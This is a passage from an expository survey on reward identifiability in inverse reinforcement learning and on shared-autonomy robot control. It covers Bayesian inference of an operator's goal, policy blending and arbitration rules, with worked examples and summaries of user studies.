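In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this observation into a general test. If all the rewards that a source of data cannot distinguish give the same result in a later application, the ambiguity is harmless for that application.

If the reward can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the state and the action, only two kinds of change to the reward leave a soft policy the same. One is potential shaping, and the other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither affects the optimal policy in the environment where the person acted. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the ranking of all policies also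 stays the same there. A perfectly optimal demonstrator generally reveals less, because their behaviour is compatible with many rankings of the worse policies. A noisily rational operator's errors are informative because they happen more often when they lose less reward.

Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment may not do so in another. In a variant of an example by Skalse, a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right, but goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives 5 for moving up and right and −1 for the other two outcomes. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. If the floor dries and the robot always moves straight right, the first reward gives 1 for the move and the second gives −1.

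Potential shaping can do harm when the controller's discount factor differs from the operator's. Suppose a robot hand can go straight to the cup or stop above it first, and shaping adds 90 to the reward for reaching the stopping point and subtracts 100 from the reward for the next step. At the operator's discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel because $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$. If the controller uses 0.95, they add up to $90 - 0.95 \times 100 = -5$, so it may avoid a stop that the operator prefers.

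Skalse proves that any difference in transition probabilities, however small, allows rewards that fit the same behaviour to disagree almost completely about policies in the new environment. The same is true of any difference in discount factors, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. These are worst-case results that allow rewards of any size. For example, if the chance of dropping the cup rises from 10% to 11%, the rewards for dropping and holding it must differ by an extra 100 to change an action's average reward by 1. A method that penalises large rewards is unlikely to choose such a pair, but the data alone do not rule it out.

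Other kinds of evidence can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, if the noise follows the exponential model and the data are unlimited. Shaping changes these comparisons because the pieces can start and end in states with different potentials. Gleave and Toyer note that making comparisons takes people more mental effort, which is a serious drawback for an operator who is already busy steering.

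### From predicting the operator to moving the arm

A shared autonomy controller uses a reward for two purposes. One is to infer the goal, which it does by predicting what the operator will do with the joystick. If the device and the scene match those in the recordings, every reward in Cao and colleagues' family gives the same prediction, so the ambiguity does not affect the inference.

To assist, the controller also optimises the reward with its own abilities, which differ from the operator's. A reward for pushing the stick towards the cup predicts the operator perfectly, but does not apply to a controller that has no stick. If an engineer translates it into a reward for moving towards the cup, the arm may push towards a cup blocked by a jug. A reward for outcomes, such as having the hand at the cup, is more useful because it applies however the arm moves. It can still lead to the wrong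 assistance if the discount factor changes or if the data determined only the reward's average over several outcomes.

Many systems avoid most of this problem by using a short list of goals, each with a reward fixed by the designer, so they don't have to estimate a separate reward for every state. They only have to infer which reward best fits the operator's movements, which is possible as long as the rewards predict different movements. Javdani and colleagues take this approach with a hand-written cost function.

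Giving each listed goal a fixed reward replaces uncertainty with assumptions. If the designer left out the operator's dislike of having the arm near their face, the controller cannot discover it by choosing among those goals. The list also has to include the operator's actual goal. The probabilities of the listed goals always sum to 1, so if the operator is reaching for something else, more data usually makes the controller more confident in whichever listed goal predicts the movements least badly.

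## Inferring an operator's goal while they act

If a fitted model of an operator predicts their inputs for a known goal, Bayes' rule can use the same predictions in reverse to infer an unknown goal from known inputs. Each goal $g$ on the list has a policy $\pi(u \mid x, g)$, derived from its cost function, which gives the probability of input $u$ when the arm is in state $x$. The belief after $T$ inputs is

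$$p(g \mid \text{inputs}) \propto p(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(u_t \mid x_t, g)$$

where $p(g)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the operator touches the joystick. The controller can update the belief after every input. It multiplies each goal's current probability by $\pi(u_t \mid x_t, g)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose cup A is to the left of the hand and cup B is equally far to the right, with even prior odds. Each push has a cost of 0.5. A push to the left adds no unnecessary cost if the operator wants A, but adds 1 if they want B, because they must also undo it. With the shortest-path approximation from Laplace's method, the push has a score of $e^0 = 1$ under A and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ under B, so it is $e$ times as likely under A. Three such pushes raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95.

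These figures depend on how consistent the operator is. The parameter $\alpha$ in the formula for noisy rationality represents this consistency. Robotics papers usually write it as $\beta$ and call it the rationality parameter. It multiplies every cost, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 flattens the user model and halves the logarithm of each likelihood ratio. The belief after three pushes is then 0.82 instead of 0.95. With a $\beta$ of 2, a single accidental push to the left raises the belief in A to 0.88.

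According to *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), earlier systems that infer the operator's intent typically set $\beta$ to 1. This value is meaningful only relative to the units of the cost.

The costs also have to suit the rate at which the controller reads the joystick. At 50 readings a second, holding the stick left for a tenth of a second produces five inputs. If each one counted as a full push, the belief in A would already be 0.993. Tying the cost to the distance moved avoids this, because each reading then covers only a small part of the movement.

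### When the machine's own motion counts as evidence

If the operator moves the arm without help, there is a shortcut that needs only the starting position and the current one. The score of each input is $e^{V_g(x_t) - Q_g(x_t, u_t)}$, where $V_g$ is the remaining cost of reaching goal $g$, and $Q_g$ is the cost of the input plus the remaining cost from the next state. When the scores are multiplied, the remaining cost at every intermediate state cancels. If the inputs cost the same under every goal, their costs cancel too when the controller compares goals, which leaves

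$$p(g \mid x_0, x_T) \propto p(g)\, e^{V_g(x_0) - V_g(x_T)}$$

The belief depends only on how much closer the hand has come to each goal. In the example, three pushes move the hand 1.5 units of cost closer to A and 1.5 further from B. The difference of 3 gives odds of $e^3$ in favor of A, or a belief of 0.95, as before. Ziebart and colleagues used a version of this formula to infer taxi drivers' destinations, and Dragan and Srinivasa used one for robot arms.

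The cancellation requires each state to result from the operator's last input alone, so it fails once the machine helps. Suppose the machine adds an equal push to each of the operator's three. The hand then moves six pushes to the left, and the shortcut gives a belief of 0.998, although the operator has provided no more evidence than before. Javdani and colleagues describe this as positive feedback, because the machine pushes towards the goals to which it already assigns high probability, and its own motion then raises those probabilities.

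The shortcut can cause worse errors than an inflated figure. If the operator stops after one push and the machine makes two more, the shortcut raises the belief from 0.73 to 0.95 without any further input from the operator. If the operator pushes three times towards A while the machine pushes towards B, the hand stays still and the shortcut leaves the belief at 0.5, when it should have risen to 0.95.

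Javdani and colleagues address this by scoring only the operator's inputs. For each input, the controller computes where that input would have taken the arm without help and compares this with what each goal would require. In all three cases, the belief about the goal then depends on how the operator moved the joystick. In Javdani and colleagues' grasping system, the arm can keep moving without operator input while the goal probabilities stay the same.

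The machine's motion can still influence the belief indirectly, because each score depends on where the hand is when the operator acts. Javdani and colleagues' manually specified cost function is lower near a target, so the belief shifts towards a target if the hand stays close to it. If the machine has moved the hand to the wrong cup and the operator pauses to see what it will do next, the pause counts as evidence for that cup.

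### Several ways to grasp one cup

If the model for a cup includes only a grasp at the rim, a movement towards the handle counts as evidence against the cup. Javdani and colleagues therefore give each target $\kappa$, or acceptable grasp, its own cost function, and combine the remaining costs with a soft minimum:

$$V_g(x) = -\log \sum_{\kappa} e^{-V_\kappa(x)}$$

The same formula combines the action-values. It provably gives the correct soft values for the goal when each action has only one possible outcome and the joint probability of a path and target decreases exponentially with their cost.

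Suppose the cup's handle is to the left of the hand and its rim is to the right, and both grasps have the same remaining cost. A push to the left has a score of 1 for someone who wants the handle and 0.37 for someone who wants the rim. The soft minimum gives the cup a score of 0.68, the average of the two. The handle now has the lower remaining cost, so it gets more weight in the next average. Two more pushes to the left give the cup scores of 0.83 and 0.92.

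The score depends only on the difference between $V_g$ and $Q_g$, so a cup with 16 grasps has no automatic advantage over a cup with one. If all 16 grasps have the same cost as one another, both before and after a push, the formula lowers $V_g$ and $Q_g$ by $\log 16$ each, and their difference is unchanged. To choose the arm's movement, Javdani and colleagues use the grasp with the lowest remaining cost instead of the soft minimum.

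### Predicting where taxis, pedestrians and cursors are going

The first tests of this kind of inference used taxi trips. The 2008 path model learned drivers' preferences for roads and turns from trips with known destinations. Ziebart and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to infer which of five places around Pittsburgh a partly completed trip would end at, with a prior based on how often the training trips ended at each place. In one example, a taxi heading west was unlikely to be going to any of the three eastern destinations. The route did little to distinguish the two western ones, so the prior mostly determined their probabilities.

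In their companion study of the same drivers, Ziebart and colleagues tested a harder version of the problem, in which the possible destinations were not fully known in advance. They tested their model on 1,881 trips kept out of the training data, without specifying how much of each trip had been observed. They compared the model with a Markov model, which learned from past trips how drivers turned on the way to each destination, and with their own implementation of Predestination, an earlier system by Krumm and Horvitz. Predestination divides the map into cells and favours destinations for which the route so far has been efficient.

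The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and actual destinations. For the two comparison methods, it shows the best result among the versions tested.

| Share of trip observed | Markov model | Predestination | Learned costs, most probable destination | Learned costs, average over the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.31 | 7.74 | 11.18 | 6.70 |
| 40% | 7.91 | 5.17 | 6.63 | 5.01 |
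| 80% | 6.94 | 3.95 | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| 90% | 6.40 | 3.69 | 3.13 | 3.32 |

The model with learned costs had its largest advantage over Predestination early in the trip, when its error was about a kilometre lower. The two methods were equally accurate by 80% of the way through the trip. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the costs, because the learned model also used individual roads instead of cells and included traffic reports and the time of day. Taxi drivers are an especially hard test, since they visit many more destinations than most people.

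Averaging over the belief reduced the early error from 11.18 to 6.70 kilometres. Averaging makes sense when the error is a distance on a map, but a robot arm reaching for one of two cups cannot use the average in the same way, because the average of their positions is an empty place on the table.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the approach to people walking. Their method learns a cost function from features of the surroundings, so it can still make predictions after the surroundings change or in a different place. According to Javdani and colleagues, the robot uses the predictions to estimate where people will be at each moment, and plans a path that avoids those places so that it can reach its destination quickly without getting in people's way.

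Moving a cursor to a target resembles steering a robot arm with a joystick. In *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012) treated past cursor movements as approximate solutions to a control problem. They learned a probabilistic model of these movements and used it to predict the intended target.

Training a model to predict movements does not necessarily make it good at inferring goals. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models*, point out that maximum entropy methods usually maximise the likelihood of the path, $p(\text{path} \mid g)$, while goal inference requires the likelihood of the goal, $p(g \mid \text{path})$. If everyone curves slightly to the right whatever they are reaching for, predicting the curve improves the path likelihood but does not help identify the goal. Gaurav and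 Ziebart instead trained the cost function to maximise the likelihood of the correct goal. They report better goal prediction on pointing tasks and on CAD-120, a dataset of human activities.

### Combining cues and allowing for a change of goal

The update so far assumes that the operator keeps the same goal throughout. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, allow the goal to change and combine several kinds of evidence. If $\theta_t^i$ is cue $i$ at time $t$, their belief is

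$$b_t(g) \propto \prod_i P(\theta_t^i \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\, b_{t-1}(g')$$

The sum allows for a change of goal since the last step, and the product then incorporates the new evidence. The probability of a change is set to 0.1 per step and divided equally among the other goals. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the same kind of rule in human-robot collaboration, with a fixed probability that the person keeps their current intention.

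In the two-cup example, suppose the operator makes three pushes towards A and then changes their mind. If the model assumes a fixed goal, the belief in A is 0.95 after the third push, and three pushes towards B only bring it back to 0.5. If it instead allows a 10% chance that the goal changes at each step, the belief is 0.91 after the third push, and two pushes towards B lower it to 0.36. The disadvantage of allowing for changes is that the belief in A never exceeds 0.94, however many times the operator pushes towards A.

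Jain and Argall tested two versions of their filter. One used only the distance from the hand to each goal, and its likelihood fell exponentially with that distance. The other added the direction of the joystick command, which they compared with the direction an automatic controller would choose for each goal. They smoothed the observations over two seconds to reduce the effect of noise and small corrections. They fitted a single rationality parameter to data from a pilot experiment and got 0.045.

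For comparison, they also tested the shortcut based on the starting and current positions, and a memoryless method that considers only the current distance. Twelve able-bodied novices used a three-axis joystick to control a six-axis arm in three object-fetching tasks and one pouring and placing task. The novices completed every goal in each task and did one extra trial per task in which they changed goals partway through. A prediction counted as correct only if the right goal's probability exceeded the next most likely goal's by more than 30 percentage points.

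The method without memory was correct significantly less often than the others, because it tended to identify the goal only near the end of the movement. The shortcut inferred a goal fastest and was correct slightly more often than the filter with both cues when the goal stayed the same, though this difference was not statistically significant. When the goal changed, the shortcut often gave a high probability to the wrong goal, and the filter with both cues had a significantly lower log loss.

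This comparison could not reveal the feedback error, because participants received no assistance while the four methods ran. In the assisted trials, Jain and Argall used only their two filters. Both include the hand's distance from each goal, so when the machine moves the hand towards a cup, the distance cue favours that cup more. The joystick cue can correct this if the operator pushes back, but unlike Javdani and colleagues' remedy, the filters do not exclude the machine's motion.

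Assistance with either filter reduced completion times and mode switches compared with unassisted control. Participants were also significantly faster with both cues than with distance alone. However, they did the unassisted trials first, the distance-filter trials second, and the trials with both cues last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

People also find this inference difficult. Jain and Argall had 12 people watch the arm replay 30 recorded movements by an expert operator, in scenes with two to four objects. The observers named the object they thought the arm was heading for, or said they were not sure. They were right more often than wrong, but were frequently unsure. The filter with both cues was correct more of the time.

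In *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, Jain (2019) repeated the study with 24 people without motor impairments and six people with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half of each group used the joystick and half used a sip-and-puff interface, which controls one axis at a time and requires six modes instead of three. This time, Jain fitted the rationality parameter to each participant by choosing the value that minimised the log loss of the goal predictions on data from a training task.

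The individual values predicted goals significantly better than values fitted to other participants. They were higher for joystick users than for sip-and-puff users, which indicates that joystick commands were more consistent with the model. But for participants with impairments, goals were often harder to infer with the joystick. Jain suggests that tremor or limited hand movement made their commands noisier. Only three participants with impairments used each interface, so the difference could also reflect who was in each group. In trials where the three joystick users with impairments kept the same goal, combining the joystick cue with distance worked no better than using distance alone.

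### New evidence and new candidate goals

Any observation that is more likely under one goal than another can be an additional cue. In their 2025 review, Farhadi and colleagues describe neural networks that learn to infer intentions from gaze, muscle signals and movement. These networks can be very accurate with enough training data, but biological signals are noisy and vary between people and within the same person. Jain and Argall note that the quality of gaze data depends on how well the eye tracker is calibrated. Multiplying the likelihoods of several cues assumes that the cues are independent once the goal is known. If an operator looks at an obstacle and steers around it, both actions are responses to the obstacle, so the filter may count the same misleading evidence twice.

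Different cues can be evidence about different parts of an operator's intention. *HINT-Blimp* (2026) infers what a person wants a robotic blimp to do from physical pushes, voice commands and the surrounding scene. The scene provides the prior over goals. Voice commands and other directional cues are evidence only about the goal, while pushes are also evidence about three shape parameters. Because a push keeps affecting the blimp's motion for some time, the filter scores its measurements in small batches as they arrive.

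Another approach infers the operator's intended path without a list of goals. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, consider search and rescue, where an operator may notice on camera a victim whose position the robot does not have. Their system predicts a cone-shaped region that the operator probably wants to enter next, then plans a path through it to the final destination.

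Zhang and colleagues trained the system with reinforcement learning entirely in simulation, using automatically generated paths in place of human driving. In a study with ten participants and a real robot, the system reduced the time people spent giving commands by 60.4% compared with direct control and by 10.1% compared with a simpler form of shared control. Most of the benefit over direct control therefore did not depend on the new prediction method.

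Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can help supply the candidate goals. Zhang and colleagues describe CASPER, a system that uses one to infer the operator's intent from their commands and the camera image, then carries out a matching skill from a library. They note that many such systems need an accurate description of the situation, in words or from visual perception, and may be limited to skills a designer has already defined.

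If a model also supplies the prior, its mistakes affect how quickly the operator can correct the belief. Suppose the operator wants cup A, but the model gives it a probability of 0.01 and cup B a probability of 0.99. If each push towards A is $e$ times as likely under A as under B, the operator has to push five times before A becomes the more probable cup. If the model leaves A off the list, its probability starts at zero and stays there after every update, however many times the operator pushes towards it.

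### Learned rewards and hand-set likelihoods

Bayes' rule works with any model that gives the probability of an input under each goal, whether or not the model comes from inverse reinforcement learning. *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (2021) uses the noisily rational formula with a hand-designed value for each force, based on how well the force points towards the goal.

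*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) trains a library of policies to copy demonstrations. It then scores each goal by how similar the operator's commands are to the robot's actions for that goal. One measure covers the last six commands, which keeps the inference stable, and another covers only the current direction, which lets the inference respond quickly when the operator changes goals.

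| Work | How it obtains the model for inference |
|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues, taxis | learns costs from recorded trips |
| Ziebart and colleagues, pedestrians | learns costs from observed walking |
| Gaurav and Ziebart | learns costs by maximising the likelihood of the correct goal |
| Javdani and colleagues | derives policies from a hand-written cost |
| Jain and Argall | uses hand-set distance and direction measures, with a fitted rationality parameter |
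| *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* | uses a hand-set measure of the direction of force |
| *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* | compares commands with policies copied from demonstrations |
| *HINT-Blimp* | compares observed and predicted velocities |
| Zhang and colleagues | trains a predictor in simulation with a reward set by the designers |

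In this group, the papers that learn a person's costs from behaviour predict the movements of taxis, pedestrians and cursors, while the systems that share control of a robot mostly use hand-set measures. The operator's direction of movement is often enough to distinguish a cup on the left from one on the right. It is much less useful when two objects lie in the same direction but call for different approaches, such as turning the wrist early for a handle. A cost learned from demonstrations could include that difference. Jain and Argall's experiments cannot show how much sooner such a cost would identify the goal, because all four methods they compared used hand-set costs or likelihoods.

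## Blending the operator's command with the robot's

Once the controller has a belief about the operator's goal, it needs a rule for turning that belief into motion while the operator is also steering. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a weighted average of two commands, which they call policy blending. At each moment the controller does three things:

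1. It infers the likeliest goal from the operator's inputs, for instance with the Bayesian update.
2. It computes the command $a$ that the robot would use to reach that goal alone.
3. It executes $\alpha a + (1-\alpha)u$, where $u$ is the operator's command.

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. Some papers use the same letter for the rationality parameter, which is unrelated. Arbitration is the rule that sets $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.3, if the operator commands the hand to move left at 10 cm/s and the robot commands it to move forward at 10 cm/s, the hand moves left at 7 cm/s and forward at 3 cm/s.

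The robot can plan its command with a different cost function from the one it uses to interpret the operator. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, explain that the robot should do what the operator wants, which may differ from what the operator manages to command. They suggest learning the planning cost by inverse optimal control from people who move the arm by hand along the path they want it to take.

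### One formula for several kinds of assistance

Many older methods fit the same formula with a particular choice of $a$ and $\alpha$.

| Kind of assistance | Robot's command $a$ | Robot's share $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover near the target | the remaining motion of the grasp | 0 until the hand is close, then 1 |
| Virtual fixture | the operator's command projected onto a set path | the stiffness of the fixture |
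| Potential field | a push away from obstacles or towards a goal | constant |

A virtual fixture guides the operator's motion along a path, as a ruler guides a pen. Suppose the path runs straight ahead and the operator pushes forward at 8 cm/s and sideways at 6 cm/s. Projecting the command onto the path keeps the forward motion and removes the sideways motion. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 the hand still drifts sideways at 3 cm/s, and with $\alpha$ at 1 it cannot leave the path. The robot's share of control can also differ between axes. In one system that Dragan and Srinivasa cite, the robot controls the orientation of a cylinder while the operator inserts it into a socket.

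In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 32 that blend inputs. Only optimisation was more common, with 41. Some recent work moves away from blending. *SoftNash* (2025), for example, models the operator and the robot as players in a game, and a single parameter sets how firmly the fixture holds the operator to the path.

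### Choosing the robot's share

Dragan and Srinivasa propose making $\alpha$ depend on how good the prediction is. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) illustrates the alternative with Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that irritated many users by offering help regardless of the situation.

The simplest measure of confidence is the distance $d$ to the predicted target:

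$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

If $D$ is 40 cm, confidence is 0 when the hand is 40 cm or more from the predicted object, 0.5 at 20 cm and 0.9 at 4 cm. This rule gives no help early in a long reach. It also produces high confidence whenever the hand passes close to the predicted object, even if the operator is reaching for something else.

A controller with a belief can use the probability of the likeliest goal instead, or the entropy of the whole belief. To make entropy comparable between scenes, one divides it by its maximum, which is $\log n$ for $n$ goals:

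$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_g b(g)\log b(g)}{\log n}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \hat H$$

The two measures can disagree considerably, as these beliefs over six goals show:

| Belief | Probability of the likeliest goal | $1 - \hat H$ |
|---|---|---|
| all six equal | 0.17 | 0 |
| one at 0.5, five at 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| two at 0.5, four at 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| one at 0.9, five at 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

When two goals are equally likely, the entropy rule gives the robot 61% of the control because the robot has ruled out the other four. That is reasonable if the two goals lie in the same direction, but if they lie on opposite sides of the hand, the robot has no good command to contribute yet.

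Whatever the measure of confidence, the designer has to decide how $\alpha$ depends on it. A hard threshold sets $\alpha$ to 0 below some confidence and to 1 above it. If the threshold is 0.5 and confidence wavers between 0.48 and 0.52, control switches back and forth between the operator and the robot. Setting $\alpha = c$ would change the robot's share by only 0.04. Many smooth rules also level off below 1 so that the operator always has some influence, but the robot can still overpower the operator if the limit is too high. If $\alpha$ stops at 0.6 and the two command full speed in opposite directions, the hand moves in the robot's direction at a fifth of full speed.

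The arm stands still whenever $\alpha a + (1-\alpha)u = 0$, but the operator can usually get it moving again by pushing in another direction. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that escape is impossible only if the robot always opposes the operator with exactly the weight that cancels the push, or if $a$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 1 whatever the operator does. They regard both cases as adversarial, but a hard threshold on distance can produce the second by accident. If the hand has reached the wrong cup and confidence depends only on the hand's position, the robot commands no further motion and the joystick has no effect. A belief that responds to the operator's inputs avoids this problem, because pushing away from the cup lowers the probability that it is the goal even while the hand is still.

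Arbitration can also confuse newcomers. *User-customizable Shared Control* (2024) therefore displays the arbitration rule's parameters in virtual reality and lets operators edit them directly.

### Timid and aggressive assistance

Earlier studies had produced conflicting results about how much assistance people want. In one, users preferred full autonomy for a complex motion-planning problem, and in another they preferred manual control for grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that these preferences depended on task difficulty and whether the robot was right.

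The researchers asked eight students to make a robot arm grasp one of two objects by moving their own arm, which was tracked by a body-tracking system. The robot predicted which object the student wanted and helped in one of two modes. In the aggressive mode, it took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. In the timid mode, its share of control rose with confidence but levelled off before it took full control. Each student used both modes on easy and hard tasks, and the robot's prediction was initially wrong in half of the tasks. To make it wrong, the researchers had the robot predict the nearest object and made the farther one the goal. The robot corrected its prediction only when the student's arm pose came closer to the right object.

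Tasks took 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, and a hard task added 22.9 seconds. When the robot predicted correctly, the aggressive mode was faster for every student on hard tasks, and the two modes took about the same time on easy tasks. When the robot predicted wrongly, the timid mode was clearly faster.

Across all trials the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower, but only because the robot was wrong so often. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive mode would save time overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that a wrong takeover added about five times as much time as a right one saved. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had only eight participants, though that is typical for the field. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of 10 among studies with more than two participants.

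The students mostly preferred the faster mode. On easy tasks where the robot predicted correctly, opinions were split, and some preferred the timid mode, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering.

That last group points to a problem for goal inference, because the students moved less precisely in the aggressive mode, which made their goals harder to predict from the recordings. Wrong takeovers had the opposite effect, as students quickly pushed against the robot and this resistance was easy to detect. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) make the general point that people change their behaviour when they receive assistance, contrary to what some assistance methods assume.

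### The average of two safe routes

Blending can fail even when the robot has inferred the right goal. Suppose an obstacle one metre wide stands between a wheelchair and a door. The operator steers round the left side, passing 0.8 metres from the obstacle's centre. The robot plans an equally safe route 0.8 metres to the right of the centre. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the average of the two routes runs into the middle of the obstacle.

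Changing $\alpha$ doesn't help much. The blended route passes $0.8(2\alpha - 1)$ metres to the right of the centre, so if we ignore the chair's width, it hits the obstacle for any $\alpha$ between about 0.19 and 0.81. Below this range the operator gets hardly any help, and above it the robot overrides a safe choice. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) describes this dilemma and argues that no rule for setting $\alpha$ resolves it in general.

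The operator and the robot disagree about the intended policy, and more confidence about the goal doesn't resolve this either, because both routes lead to the same door. As confidence rises, a smooth arbitration rule moves $\alpha$ through the dangerous range, while a hard threshold skips it. Replanning at every step helps only if the chair drifts far enough to one side for the robot's best route to switch.

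Trautman explains the failure with probabilities. Treat the operator's preferred position as a bell curve around $u$ with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and the robot's as a bell curve around $a$ with variance $\sigma_a^2$. The position that maximises the product of the two curves is

$$\alpha a + (1-\alpha)u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

Policy blending averages the operator's command with the robot's. Averaging is right when each side has a single preferred position and tolerates small deviations from it. In front of an obstacle, the robot's preference curve over positions should have two peaks, one for each safe route, but blending keeps only the higher peak before it averages.

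Trautman's remedy is to keep both routes. Suppose the robot gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand one 0.4, and the two variances add up to 0.25. The right-hand route is 1.6 metres from the operator's, which multiplies its weight by $e^{-1.6^2/(2 \times 0.25)} \approx 0.006$. The left-hand route matches the operator's and keeps its full weight, so it ends up with 99% of the total and the robot helps the operator round the left side. Trautman proves that blending is suboptimal in general when either the operator's or the robot's distribution has more than one peak, but the paper reports no experiments.

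Trautman also objects that policy blending counts the operator's inputs twice, once to infer the goal and again in the average. An accidental push to the left shifts the belief towards goals on the left and also moves the arm left. The objection is sound if the inputs are only evidence about where to go. But operators also care about feeling in control, which is a reason to let their commands move the arm directly.

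Other researchers avoid averaging motor commands. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* combines human and robot input to select a wheelchair's next local destination. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, model interactions in which the robot proposes an action and the person accepts or rejects it, which requires the person to pay attention to every proposal.

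### Entropy inside a predictive controller

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) puts the entropy rule inside a predictive controller, which plans ten steps ahead and replans as it goes. In this study from Amazon, people used a game controller and a camera view to pick items out of a container with a robot arm, while an eye tracker on the monitor recorded where they looked.

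The controller chooses hand positions $p$ that minimise

$$\hat H\, \|p - p_u\|^2 + (1-\hat H) \sum_g b(g)\, \|p - x_g\|^2$$

where $p_u$ is the position the operator commands and $x_g$ is the position of goal $g$. Without other constraints, the minimum is at

$$p = \hat H\, p_u + (1 - \hat H)\sum_g b(g)\, x_g$$

This is again a blend, with $\alpha = 1 - \hat H$ and the average position of the goals as the robot's target. If two items are equally likely to be the goal, that target lies in the empty space between them, and the controller's limits on speed and distance from obstacles don't correct this.

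Genua and colleagues compared their controller with two others. One leaves all control to the operator until the hand is near the target, then finishes the approach on its own. The other weights all possible targets by their distance from the hand. Twenty participants used each controller to pick up three of six items in a set order.

| Average per item, or rating out of 7 | Entropy rule | Takeover near a known target | Distance weighting |
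|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval time | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |
| "The robot understood my intentions" | 6.35 | 6.10 | 3.00 |

The differences in time, path length and input were all significant. Distance weighting worked poorly because the items lay close together, and it sometimes pulled the hand towards the wrong one. Ratings of the entropy rule and the takeover method did not differ significantly on any of ten questions, so participants gave up much more control without feeling that they had.

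The takeover method was less than half as fast, even though it receives its target in advance. It does not use that knowledge until the hand is close, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of helping early. A comparison with a controller that knew the target and helped from the start would be a harder test of the inference.

Genua and colleagues infer the goal by scoring gaze and motion with hand-chosen Gaussian likelihoods, which are bell curves around the expected observation, rather than by using a learned reward. The belief in one item reached 90% after 2.60 seconds on average. The inference may have relied mostly on gaze, since people who have been told which item to pick are likely to look straight at it, but they leave a test without gaze to future work. The paper describes the motion cue inconsistently, as the operator's directional input in some places and as the arm's motion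 in others. If it is the arm's motion, the inference is prone to the positive feedback that Javdani and colleagues described.

### Learning when to help

A designer can also learn the arbitration rule from data. In *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2019), people moved a simulated gripper with hand gestures. The operator controls the gripper's speed, and $\alpha$ determines how far the controller turns the operator's direction towards the robot's. After each trial the true goal is known, so the system can work out the best $\alpha$ for every moment. If the robot's direction was 40 degrees from the operator's and the best direction was 10 degrees along the way, the best $\alpha$ was 0.25. If the robot was heading for the wrong object, on the other side of the operator's direction from the best one, the best $\alpha$ was 0.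 A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, learns to predict these values from the state, the goal scores and the operator's command.

Recordings of unassisted control contain no examples of people resisting the robot, so Oh and colleagues collected new trials with the current network in charge, added them to the training data and retrained. In a pilot with five people, the learned rule gave completion times similar to those of a hand-made rule in an earlier pilot with eight. The earlier pilot also showed that arbitration depends heavily on the prediction. The goal predictor had learned from scenes without obstacles, so it misread the curved paths people took around them. Participants had to "fight" the controller and were slightly slower with assistance than with direct control.

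In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) train the belief and the arbitration rule together. In their system, BRACE, a neural network sets $\alpha$ from the state, the probability of every goal and features of the surroundings, such as nearby obstacles. BRACE computes the belief using the noisily rational formula with a hand-designed cost, which is 0.7 times the error in the direction of the operator's input plus 0.3 times the error in its size. They first fit this belief model to 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both the network and the belief model to improve task performance.

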